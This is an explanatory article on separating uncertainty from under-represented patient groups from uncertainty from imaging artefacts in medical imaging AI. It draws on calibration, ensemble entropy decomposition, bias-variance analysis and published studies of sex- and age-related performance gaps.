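# Telling apart uncertainty from under-represented patient groups and uncertainty from imaging artefacts in clinical AI

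## Why the source of a medical model's uncertainty matters

Hospitals use machine learning models to help read medical images, for example to look for bleeding on a brain scan or pneumonia on a chest radiograph. Many of these models attach a probability to each answer. A clinician learns from a middling probability that the case is unsettled, but not why. One common cause of uncertainty is under-representation, meaning the training data had too few examples of a kind of patient, scanner or acquisition setting for the model to learn it well. Another is an imaging artefact, a feature of the image that comes from the acquisition (for instance, from motion, noise or interference) and not from the patient's anatomy or disease.

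Suppose two patients with suspected strokes each have a brain MRI, and a model for detecting haemorrhage gives both scans a probability of 0.5. The first patient is 24 and lay still, so the scan is clear, but nearly all the patients in the training data were over 50. The second patient is 70, an age well represented in the training data, but moved during the scan, which blurred parts of the image.

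The 24-year-old's image is good, but it needs a radiologist who has seen many young brains to interpret it. In the longer run, the developers need more scans from young patients. The 70-year-old needs a new scan, or at least a repeat of the blurry part.

If the hospital swaps these responses, both patients are worse off. Rescanning the 24-year-old takes time that a stroke patient may not have, and the score will probably stay the same because the new scan will be another clear image of a kind that the training data barely covered. The hospital may also record an acquisition fault when the problem was in the training data. The 70-year-old's scan goes to a radiologist, who has to read the same blurred image. If the developers then collect more scans of 70-year-olds, they add to a group that already had enough examples.

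Motion artefacts can make AI tools less accurate. Krag, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI*, examined the scans of 775 patients with suspected stroke at a Danish hospital and found motion artefacts in 57 of them (7.4%). A commercial AI tool for detecting haemorrhage was 67% accurate on those scans and 88% accurate on the rest. The radiologists' reports were also less accurate on the motion-affected scans, at 93% compared with almost 100%. Only 12 patients in the whole cohort had a haemorrhage, so the evidence is limited, and 18 of the tool's 19 errors on the motion-affected scans were false alarms. The artefacts made no significant difference for ischaemic lesions or tumours.

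Repeating a scan is a common remedy, but it costs money. In the Danish cohort, 12.4% of the scans included repeated sequences (an MRI exam consists of several sequences that show the tissue in different ways). The review *Motion Mitigation Techniques for Abdominal and Cardiac MR Imaging* estimates that nearly 20% of MRI exams need at least one repeat because of motion, and that the lost productivity costs more than $100,000 per scanner each year.

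### What the probability means

The model in the example is an image classifier, which assigns each image to one of a fixed set of categories, here haemorrhage or no haemorrhage. Developers train a classifier on images that experts have labelled. Many now start with a network that has learned general features from a very large dataset, then fine-tune it on the labelled images for their task. *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation* (Jiao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach across medical imaging.

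The network itself is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. For each image it produces one raw score per category, and a function named softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the raw score for category k and p_k is the resulting probability. During training, an algorithm compares the probabilities with the expert's label and adjusts the weights to lower a penalty. The penalty is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 0.15 when that probability is 0.9 and 3.32 when it is 0.1.

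Training with cross-entropy pushes a network's outputs towards real frequencies. If 30 out of 100 indistinguishable training images show a haemorrhage, the average penalty is lowest when the network outputs 0.3 for all of them. But this applies only to images that resemble the training images. For an image unlike them (an out-of-distribution image), softmax still returns numbers that add up to one, but training hasn't determined what those numbers should be.

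Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should turn out to be correct. To measure how far a model departs from this, they sort its predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. The result is the expected calibration error:

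ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

In this formula B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, and n is the number of predictions in all.

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were markedly overconfident, and that much of this could be corrected by temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one constant before the softmax step. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) later reported in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the most recent image classifiers then available were among the best calibrated, so overconfidence does not simply grow with accuracy. Overconfidence remains a risk where medical data are scarce. In *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning*, Pakravan (2026) trained a classifier for cocaine use disorder using brain scans from 138 people. The classifier was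 right 80% of the time, but its expected calibration error was 0.127, and it gave some of its wrong answers confidences of up to 95%.

Good calibration would still not help the hospital decide whether to send a scan to a reader or repeat it. Suppose a model gives a hundred scans a haemorrhage probability of 0.5. Fifty are clear scans of unusual patients, fifty are blurry scans of typical patients, and half of each group show a haemorrhage. The model is perfectly calibrated on these scans, but its scores don't distinguish the two groups. Temperature scaling cannot separate them either, because it gives scans with equal scores the same adjusted score.

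### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers divide uncertainty into two types. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much training data developers add, because the input does not determine the answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more relevant training data would reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions, whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put the chance at one half both times, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

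If a system must answer at once, it may not matter whether its uncertainty comes from an under-represented patient group or an imaging artefact, since the best guess is the same either way. The source does matter when someone can decline to decide, delay the decision or gather more information, and a hospital can usually do all of these.

According to a tutorial by the medical-imaging research team CREATIS-MYRIAD, when aleatoric uncertainty is high, the clinician can run other tests to resolve the ambiguity, and the developer can consider giving the model additional kinds of input. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the clinician should not rely on the prediction, and the developer should look for more relevant data. *Before the Clinic* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty in terms of insufficient training data for a patient's subgroup (a set of patients who share an attribute such as age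 band, sex, ethnicity or skin tone), and similarly treats it as a signal that the model should abstain.

Clinicians seem to see the difference between the two types of uncertainty even when the types aren't named. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about AI prescribing, gave clinicians one unlabelled scenario of each type, and 59.8% answered that the two called for fundamentally different approaches to reviewing the case. In the aleatoric scenario, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the system to abstain. In the epistemic scenario, 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9% wanted the system to abstain. The survey did not cover imaging.

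### Measuring the two types with an ensemble

*Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) explains that a single classifier's probability can, in theory, approximate aleatoric uncertainty at best, and that developers need separate methods to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks that developers train separately for the same task. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommended five networks as a default. Developers train each network on the whole training set, but with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities. Where training examples are dense, they constrain the answer, and the members' predictions should be similar.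 Where examples are sparse, many different networks fit the data equally well, so the random start has more influence on which one training produces. Ensemble disagreement, or how much the members' predictions differ on one image, is therefore the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of answers from one network. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step. In Monte Carlo dropout, the user leaves dropout on after training, runs each new image through the network many times, and compares the outputs. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave a theoretical reason to treat dropout as approximate Bayesian inference, which averages over all the models that the data leave plausible. The method avoids training several networks, but it requires repeated runs for every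 image, and the approximation may be poor.

Either method leaves the user with several probabilities for one image, and the usual way to split them uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of "yes", the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. For M members with outputs p₁ to p_M and mean p̄, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the standard formulas:

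- Total uncertainty = H(p̄), the entropy of the mean prediction.
- Aleatoric uncertainty = (1/M) Σ H(p_m), the mean of the members' own entropies.
- Epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric, a quantity known as the mutual information.

The reasoning is that fixing on one member removes all doubt about which model is right, so whatever entropy that member's output still has must come from the data. What is left over comes from the differences between members. Here is the arithmetic for five members that estimate the probability of a haemorrhage:

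| Outputs of the five members | Mean | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

In the row with mixed outputs, each output of 0.95 or 0.05 has an entropy of 0.286 bits, and the output of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit. The mean entropy is (4 × 0.286 + 1) / 5, or about 0.43 bits. Subtracting this from the total of 1 bit leaves 0.57 bits for the epistemic part. A clinician who saw only the mean output of 0.5 could not distinguish this case from one in which every member outputs 0.5. Ideally, the 70-year-old's blurry scan would produce five outputs near 0.5, and the 24-year-old's clear scan would produce the mixed outputs.

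In the row of identical 0.95s, the epistemic value is zero because the five networks agree, but networks that learned from the same narrow data can agree on a wrong answer. Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance, and their experiments are among those that cast doubt on whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be separated in practice.

### The common shortcut

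Much writing on medical imaging turns the two definitions into a rule that artefacts cause aleatoric uncertainty and rare groups cause epistemic uncertainty. The artefact half goes back at least to Kendall and Gal (2017), who named sensor noise and motion noise as examples of aleatoric uncertainty in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* Korreman and Ren (2025) present the rule as a table in *Understanding and leveraging uncertainties in autosegmentation for radiotherapy*, listing motion artefacts and low signal as aleatoric, and scanner differences and population shift between institutions as epistemic. Pakravan likewise treats head motion as aleatoric and scanner shifts as epistemic for brain networks, and *MedFormer-UR* (2026) treats image noise as aleatoric and rare pathologies as epistemic for classification.

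The rule that artefacts cause aleatoric uncertainty and under-represented patient groups cause epistemic uncertainty is only partly true, so a hospital can't rely on it to rescan when aleatoric uncertainty is high and call a reader when epistemic uncertainty is high. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more training data would reduce, and more data would help with many artefacts. For example, a model trained without blurred images may fail on a mildly blurred scan where the lesion is still visible, while a model trained on many such scans may have little trouble. The review *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* more carefully attributes aleatoric uncertainty to artefacts that destroy the underlying signal, such as a disconnected lead.

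An unfamiliar artefact can also raise epistemic uncertainty. In *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement*, an ensemble for microscope images of liver tissue produced high epistemic uncertainty at an air bubble on the slide. That is a single illustrative image, but a common test design relies on the same assumption. The tutorial *UQMIA* (2026), for example, uses deliberately corrupted radiographs as its out-of-distribution cases.

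Images from a rare subgroup may be harder to read even when they are well represented and well acquired, which is known as intrinsic difficulty. More data from that subgroup would then remove only some of the uncertainty.

Authors often call aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible", but a new scan may recover in minutes what a badly blurred one has lost, even though more training data cannot. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one holds fixed. Adding a new measurement to the input may make aleatoric uncertainty disappear or become epistemic. This may be why authors draw the line in different places. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) counts variability in measurement as epistemic. Korreman and Ren list disagreement between expert annotators as aleatoric, whereas Ziaee and Ovens (2026),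 in *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation*, list it as epistemic.

Korreman and Ren add that the distinction is "often approximate in practice". That could lead a hospital to handle the 70-year-old's scan wrongly. If the training data held few blurry scans, the five networks may well disagree about this one, and the epistemic number will rise. A hospital that followed the shortcut would then send the blurry scan to a radiologist instead of rescanning the patient.

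## Uncertainty from too few examples of a patient group

The 24-year-old in the stroke example had a clear scan, but nearly all the training scans came from patients over 50. To correct this gap, developers need to know what kind of example was missing, because a group can be under-represented in several ways.

A patient group can be under-represented in three ways. The simplest is that the training data contain few patients from the group, as when only 200 of 10,000 scans (2%) come from people under 30. The group may also include few diseased patients. If only four of those 200 scans showed a haemorrhage, the network had very few examples of a bleed in a young brain. Finally, there may be few images in the region of image space that the group occupies. In image space, each image is a point, and similar images lie close together. The scan of a 24-year-old whose brain looks much like a 50-year-old's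 lies in a crowded region, even though the 24-year-old belongs to a rare age band. A scan of a patient from a common age band may lie in an almost empty region, as may a scan from a rare type of scanner.

A training set can include many patients from a group but few or none who have the disease. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* compared classifiers that detect peripheral artery disease using an imaging technique that combines light and ultrasound. The classifiers were trained on data with different ratios of disease between the sexes, and in the most extreme version every diseased patient was male. Such data may include many women, but a network can lower its training loss by recognising women and ruling out the disease.

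### Why few examples make predictions vary

Variance is how much the prediction for one image would change if developers repeated the project many times, each time with a new sample of patients from the same hospitals.

Suppose half of all young patients with a certain faint spot on the scan have a haemorrhage. The proportion with a haemorrhage will usually fall between 0.47 and 0.53 in a sample of 1,000 such patients, but could easily be 0.3 or 0.7 in a sample of 10. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is about 0.016 for 1,000 patients and 0.16 for 10. Training pulls the network's output towards the proportion in the training sample, so with 10 patients the output depends heavily on which patients happened to be included.

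Real images don't fall into such neat sets, and a network can also use what it learned from other patients. But *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) explains that the network loses this help when it is very flexible and the groups differ a lot, because the majority's images then do little to constrain predictions for the minority. A group with 2% of the images also has little weight in the average penalty, so training may settle on a solution that suits the majority even when the network could serve both groups.

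An ensemble captures only some of this variance, because its members share one training set and a new sample of patients could shift all of them together. Developers can estimate the effect of the sample with the bootstrap, which draws many new training sets at random from the existing one, allowing repeats, and trains a model on each. But if the original data contain only four young patients with a haemorrhage, the bootstrap can only repeat or omit those four.

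### When scarcity does not show up as uncertainty

A model may perform well on a patient group with few training examples if the group's images resemble the majority's. When Petersen and colleagues raised the share of women in a fixed-size training set for detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI, performance improved slightly for both women and men. They suggest that male and female brain scans differ little once software has aligned them to a standard template, whereas male and female chest X-rays differ more.

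*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) tested the effect of a group's share of the training data more widely. Models were fine-tuned on datasets of constant size, with one group making up from 0% to 100% of the data in steps of ten percentage points. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether its fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data contained none from that source.

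The best predictor of this sensitivity was how far apart the network placed the two groups internally. The layer before a network's output turns each image into a list of numbers, and Alloula and colleagues measured how much these lists differed between groups with the same diagnosis. Their main measure, total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They proved that if the distance is at most ε, and only the network's final layer changes, then a new mix of training data can change a group's accuracy by no more than

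2ε + the change in overall accuracy.

With a distance of 0.02 and no change overall, the group's accuracy could move by at most 4 percentage points.

In two large radiology models, X-ray view and imaging procedure separated the images more than age, ethnicity or gender. Balancing the data by view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but balancing by gender or race had little effect. Alloula and colleagues warn that such results apply only to the coarse groups they used, such as white and non-white patients. Most of their experiments also started from a network that had already seen both groups, although the pattern held when they trained networks from scratch.

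Having too few examples can also cause errors without raising variance, if the networks apply a pattern learned from other patients to an unfamiliar image. Suppose nearly all the haemorrhages in the training data came with signs of small-vessel disease, which is common in old age. Five networks might all learn to rely on these signs, and all assign a haemorrhage probability of 0.05 to a 24-year-old who has a haemorrhage but no such signs. All five would be wrong, with almost no disagreement between them.

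### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into parts that have different remedies. For squared error, where the outcome Y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, the split for group g is

error_g = E[(ȳ − y*)²] + E[(ŷ − ȳ)²] + E[(Y − y*)²]

Here ŷ is the prediction of a model trained on one sample, ȳ is the average prediction over many possible training samples, and y* is the best possible prediction from the image. E is the average over the group's images, outcomes and possible training samples. The terms are, in order, squared bias, variance and noise.

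Suppose 20% of patients whose scans look like the 24-year-old's have a haemorrhage, so y* is 0.2. Suppose also that half of all possible training samples lead to a prediction of 0.1 and half to 0.7, so the average prediction is 0.4. The squared bias is then (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The noise, which would remain even with a perfect model, is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the total error is 0.29.

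Chen and colleagues and Petersen and colleagues suggest broadly similar causes and remedies for each term:

| Term | What can raise it in one group | What can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A model too rigid to fit both groups, or training that favours the majority | A more flexible model, separate models for each group, or additional inputs |
| Variance | Few examples, or unusually varied ones | More examples from the group, or a less flexible model |
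| Noise | Images that do not settle the answer | Better or additional measurements |

Petersen and colleagues equate variance with epistemic uncertainty and noise with aleatoric uncertainty. Bias is harder to classify, but when it arises because training favoured the majority, it is epistemic, since more examples from the minority would reduce it. However, ensemble disagreement does not measure this bias, as the example of the five networks that agreed on 0.05 illustrates.

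The performance gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise (N), bias (B) and variance (V):

gap = |(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|

These differences can cancel out, so equal performance doesn't show that both groups have enough data. Two groups may have the same error because one has too little data and the other has less informative images. Chen and colleagues also proved that if the noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap in error without new information only if it has more bias or variance than the best possible model. In practice, that could mean making predictions worse for the group whose images are easier to read.

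### Learning curves by group

Developers can estimate variance by resampling, but bias and noise are difficult to estimate directly for inputs as complex as images. Chen and colleagues therefore propose tracking each group's error as the training set grows. Developers train models on random subsets of increasing size, measure the error for each group on held-out cases, and fit a curve of the form

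error_g(n) = α n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training examples from the group. The first part shrinks as n grows. The floor, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind, and it combines noise with any bias that more data would not remove.

The following invented example has two groups with the same error today:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 100 | 2,500 |
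| Fitted curve | n^(−0.5) + 0.10 | n^(−0.5) + 0.18 |
| Error now | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Error with four times as many examples | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Error with unlimited examples | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Collecting 300 more patients from group A would cut its error by a quarter. Collecting 7,500 more from group B would barely help.

Chen and colleagues tested this on census records by predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. The gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners whom the model missed) fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. With the full dataset the gap was about 0.06, and extrapolating the fitted curves gives 0.04 with unlimited data. The gap in false positives was about 0.08, and more data of the same kind would not narrow it.

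In one study, a model predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Its error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, even though White patients made up 70.8%. A group's share of the training set can therefore be a poor predictor of how well the model performs for that group.

One reason is that groups can learn from each other's data. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, added a term for this:

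error_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the number from everyone. If τ_g is large, the group benefits from any patient's data. If developers train a separate model for each group, τ_g is zero. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that separate models had higher error rates for both groups. However, *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that the same estimation error in a shared model can reduce accuracy more for one group than for another because their inputs are distributed differently.

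Learning curves give only a rough estimate of what more data would achieve. Chen and colleagues warn that the error floor is hard to estimate because, at practical sample sizes, most of the error tends to be the part that shrinks with more data. Alloula and colleagues found that power-law fits by group changed substantially with small changes in the data, and used straight lines instead. The problem is likely to be worst for the smallest groups, for which a reliable estimate matters most.

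### Intrinsic difficulty

A high floor may mean that a group's images are inherently harder to diagnose from. Petersen and colleagues describe two main sources of this difficulty. The body may obscure what the image should show, as in abdominal ultrasound of patients with obesity, or the outcome may depend on something the image doesn't record, such as hormone levels, which fluctuate more in women and matter for many diagnoses. Adding patients to the dataset would not supply the missing information, but a different measurement might.

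Wrong labels can make a patient group's cases look intrinsically difficult. If the labels for older patients contain more random mistakes, a model will appear to do worse on that group even when its answers are right. Petersen and colleagues therefore advise checking the labels before looking for other causes of a performance gap.

A group can be harder to learn without having more uncertainty that extra data cannot remove. *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026) used brain images constructed so that one group had more challenging anatomy. Over-representing the harder group in the training data reduced the gap between the groups, and a model trained only on that group still worked well on the other. In this case, the harder group needed more examples, so its difficulty was not a reason to stop collecting data.

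Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, define formally what no model can fix. They ask what accuracy the best possible classifier would reach if its designer knew the data distribution exactly and had to keep the gap between groups below a chosen limit α:

F(α) = max_h P(h(X) = Y), subject to gap(h) ≤ α

Here h ranges over all possible classifiers. Wang and colleagues use this ceiling to measure aleatoric discrimination, the part inherent in the data distribution. Epistemic discrimination is how far a real model's accuracy falls below the ceiling under the same limit. If the ceiling is 85% and a hospital's model reaches 80%, its epistemic discrimination is five percentage points, and more data of the same kind would not take any model past 85%.

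More data can remove only some epistemic discrimination, because the term also covers the effects of poor choices of model and training method. Better data can raise the ceiling. On standard tabular datasets of personal records, Wang and colleagues found that existing fairness methods already came close to the ceiling, but that aleatoric discrimination grew when the groups had different patterns of missing values. Filling in those values would reduce aleatoric discrimination, whereas adding more incomplete records would not.

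### Sex balance in chest X-ray data

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known experiment on under-representation in medical imaging. The team used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for 14 diseases. They trained networks on sets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female. The male and female sets had the same number of images for each disease, so a shortage of diseased patients in one sex could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one.

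Networks trained on one sex did worse on the other. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the training data, networks performed significantly worse on that sex, on average, than when trained on balanced data. Networks trained on balanced data did not perform significantly worse on either sex than networks trained on that sex alone, even though half their training images came from the other sex. This fits Rolf and colleagues' point about shared data. Larrazabal and colleagues confirmed the main pattern with two other network designs and with CheXpert, another large chest X-ray collection.

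Petersen and colleagues point out that, in the same results, networks trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Under-representation of women can't explain this gap. Breast tissue can obscure the lungs on an X-ray, so it seemed plausible that women's images were intrinsically harder to classify.

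Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, using one image per patient so that people with dozens of X-rays would not dominate. On the NIH images, models again performed better on men for pneumothorax, whatever the share of women in the training data, but on CheXpert the gap favoured women. A gap caused by a fixed anatomical difference should not change direction between datasets. The gap also remained when the researchers cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image to remove the breasts.

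Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, traced much of the gap to chest drains, the tubes used to treat pneumothorax. Their networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. In the NIH data, drains appeared in 49.5% of the labelled pneumothorax images from men and 42.8% of those from women, which would make the men's cases easier to spot. In CheXpert, the main difference was among patients without pneumothorax, where 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had drains. This would cause more false alarms in men and could account for the reversal.

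When Olesen and colleagues balanced the CheXpert test set so that men and women had chest drains at equal rates, the gap was no longer significant. The explanation is less certain for the NIH data, where the gap was first seen, because they didn't have the labels to run the same test. Still, drains probably explain much of the gap, which had seemed to come first from too few examples and then from intrinsic difficulty.

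### Age and breast MRI

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) tested more directly whether balanced data would remove an age-related gap in breast MRI segmentation, the task of outlining the tumour. Their audit, *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used MAMA-MIA, a dataset of 1,506 breast cancer cases from several centres. The dataset includes outlines by expert radiologists and automated outlines from a network trained on other data. Parikh and colleagues scored segmentations by the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlined regions divided by their combined size, so a perfect match scores 1.

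The automated outlines were less accurate for younger patients. Parikh and colleagues tested whether unequal numbers of patients could explain such a gap by training new networks on 349 patients from each age group, using the expert outlines. They then trained another set of networks in which every age group also had the same mix of 143 easy and 206 hard cases.

| Mean Dice score | Up to 40 | 40–55 | 55 and over | Largest gap |
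|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated outlines | 0.808 | 0.820 | 0.861 | 0.053 |
| Trained on equal numbers by age | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Trained on equal numbers and difficulty | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.768 | 0.036 |

The gap was statistically significant in both experiments. The drop from 0.053 to 0.040 doesn't show that balancing removed a quarter of the gap, because the automated outlines came from a different network with different training data. The gap is small compared with the variation between patients. The standard deviation within each age group was around 0.2, and age explained only about 1% of the variation in the accuracy of the automated outlines.

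Parikh and colleagues also graded the age-balanced networks against the automated outlines, and the gap appeared to be 0.056, 40% larger than against the expert outlines. Training on the automated outlines widened the true gap to 0.066. The gap was 0.042 when they replaced the best expert outlines with automated ones in the youngest group only, and 0.057 when they did so in the oldest group only. They interpreted both results as no meaningful change, though the second is a sizeable increase. In a companion paper, *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (2025), they found that the age effect in the automated outlines persisted after they adjusted for the centre that supplied the data.

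Parikh and colleagues conclude that younger patients' cases are intrinsically harder to learn. A common explanation is that younger women have denser breasts, which can hide the edges of a tumour. *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (2026), a later competition on the same dataset, compared entrants' results by age, breast density and menopausal status, but its organisers did not assume that any of these factors caused the differences.

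The audit rules out unequal numbers as the whole explanation, since the gap remained when the numbers were equal. More young patients might still help, because the researchers balanced the data by removing older patients, so the networks were never trained on more than 349 young ones. Tumours in the youngest group were also 66% larger on average than in the oldest and varied more in size. A group with more varied cases can need more examples to reach the same variance, so 349 patients may be enough for one age group and too few for another. A learning curve that extended well beyond 349 young patients would help show whether the error for young patients is close to its floor.

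## Uncertainty from imaging artefacts and poor image quality

In the stroke example, the 70-year-old's movement damaged the scan. MRI artefacts also come from the physics of the method and the scanner's hardware, according to *Basic Artifacts*.

### How artefacts arise

A camera records brightness point by point. An MRI scanner instead measures how strongly each of many striped patterns, from broad to very fine, contributes to the image. Radiologists call these raw measurements k-space, and a calculation named the Fourier transform adds the patterns together to produce the image. For one row of N pixels, leaving out a constant scale factor, the sum is

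I(x) = Σ_k S(k) · exp(2πi kx / N)

Here S(k) is the measurement for pattern k, and the size of I(x) gives the brightness at position x. If interference adds an error e to a single measurement S(k₀), I(x) changes by e · exp(2πi k₀x / N) at every pixel in the row, which puts stripes across the whole image.

| Artefact | What goes wrong | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | The patient moves between measurements, so they describe different positions | Blurring, ripples beside edges (ringing) or faint displaced copies (ghosting) |
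| Radio-frequency spike | A burst of interference corrupts one or a few measurements | Dark stripes over the image |
| Noise | Random fluctuations affect all the measurements | Grain |
| Blur from low resolution | The scanner does not measure the finest patterns | Soft edges |
| Wrap-around, or aliasing | The field of view is smaller than the body part | Anatomy from outside the frame appears on the opposite side |

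The same cause, such as patient movement, can produce different artefacts from one scan to the next. A single nod may blur the image, while regular movement such as breathing tends to produce ghosts in predictable places.

The remedy depends on the type of artefact. *A Decoupled Uncertainty Model for MRI Segmentation Quality Estimation* (Shaw, Sudre et al., 2021) points out that noise may call for an engineer to inspect the scanner, whereas motion may call for the patient to come back. Metal implants distort the image around them, and repeating the scan with the same settings would reproduce the distortion. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports from clinical shadowing that scans of patients with implants needed different scanner settings.

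In an X-ray or a photograph, each sensor element records one small part of the picture, so a single bad measurement spoils only one spot. Movement still blurs the image, and X-ray images also become grainy when too few photons reach the detector. If an element detects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N, so the noise is 10% of the signal at 100 photons and 1% at 10,000. Photographs of the skin or retina more often have poor focus, glare or uneven light.

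### Lost information and unfamiliar appearance

An artefact can destroy information, as when motion smears a small bleed into the tissue around it. It can also make the image look unlike the training images, even if the bleed is still visible. A photographic negative keeps the information in the original, since anyone could reverse it, but a network trained on ordinary photographs may fail on it because it looks unfamiliar. A black patch over the bleed is almost entirely a loss of information, because no amount of training would let a network recover what the patch covers.

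Most imaging artefacts raise both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026) explain that poor image quality raises aleatoric uncertainty, but may also shift the image away from the training data and so increase ensemble disagreement. They therefore do not label their ensemble's scores as either aleatoric or epistemic.

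An invented example puts numbers on the two effects. Suppose a clear scan of the 70-year-old would let a perfect model give a haemorrhage probability of either 0.95 or 0.05. On the blurry scan, the best possible probability is 0.7. A network that has never trained on blurry scans gives 0.1 instead. Its expected cross-entropy penalty is

−0.7 log₂ 0.1 − 0.3 log₂ 0.9 = 2.37 bits

This penalty has three parts:

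| Part of the penalty | Bits | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt that even a clear scan would leave | 0.29 | A different kind of test |
| Information destroyed by the blur | 0.59 | A new scan |
| The network's unfamiliarity with blur | 1.49 | Training on blurry scans, or a new scan |

The best possible answer for the blurry scan, a probability of 0.7, has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Training on many blurry scans could reduce the penalty to 0.88 bits but no further, because the missing information is not in the image. A new, clear scan could reduce it to 0.29 bits, so the blur accounts for 0.59 of the 0.88 bits.

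The network's output does not show any of this. A probability of 0.1 has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the network appears more certain than a perfect model would be. A network can learn that blur makes the answer uncertain only if its training data include blurry scans with both answers.

### Quality depends on the task

Shaw and colleagues show two brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) that trained analysts had marked as unusable because of motion. In one, the artefact crosses the brain and interferes with segmenting the grey matter. In the other, it lies at the bottom of the image and leaves the brain clear, so a model could still have segmented the grey matter, although someone who needed to examine the neck might have wanted a new scan.

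Conversely, a radiologist may be able to read a scan that is too poor for reliable automated measurement. The same scan may also be good enough for some questions but not others. In the Danish stroke cohort, for instance, motion clearly affected the AI tool only for haemorrhage.

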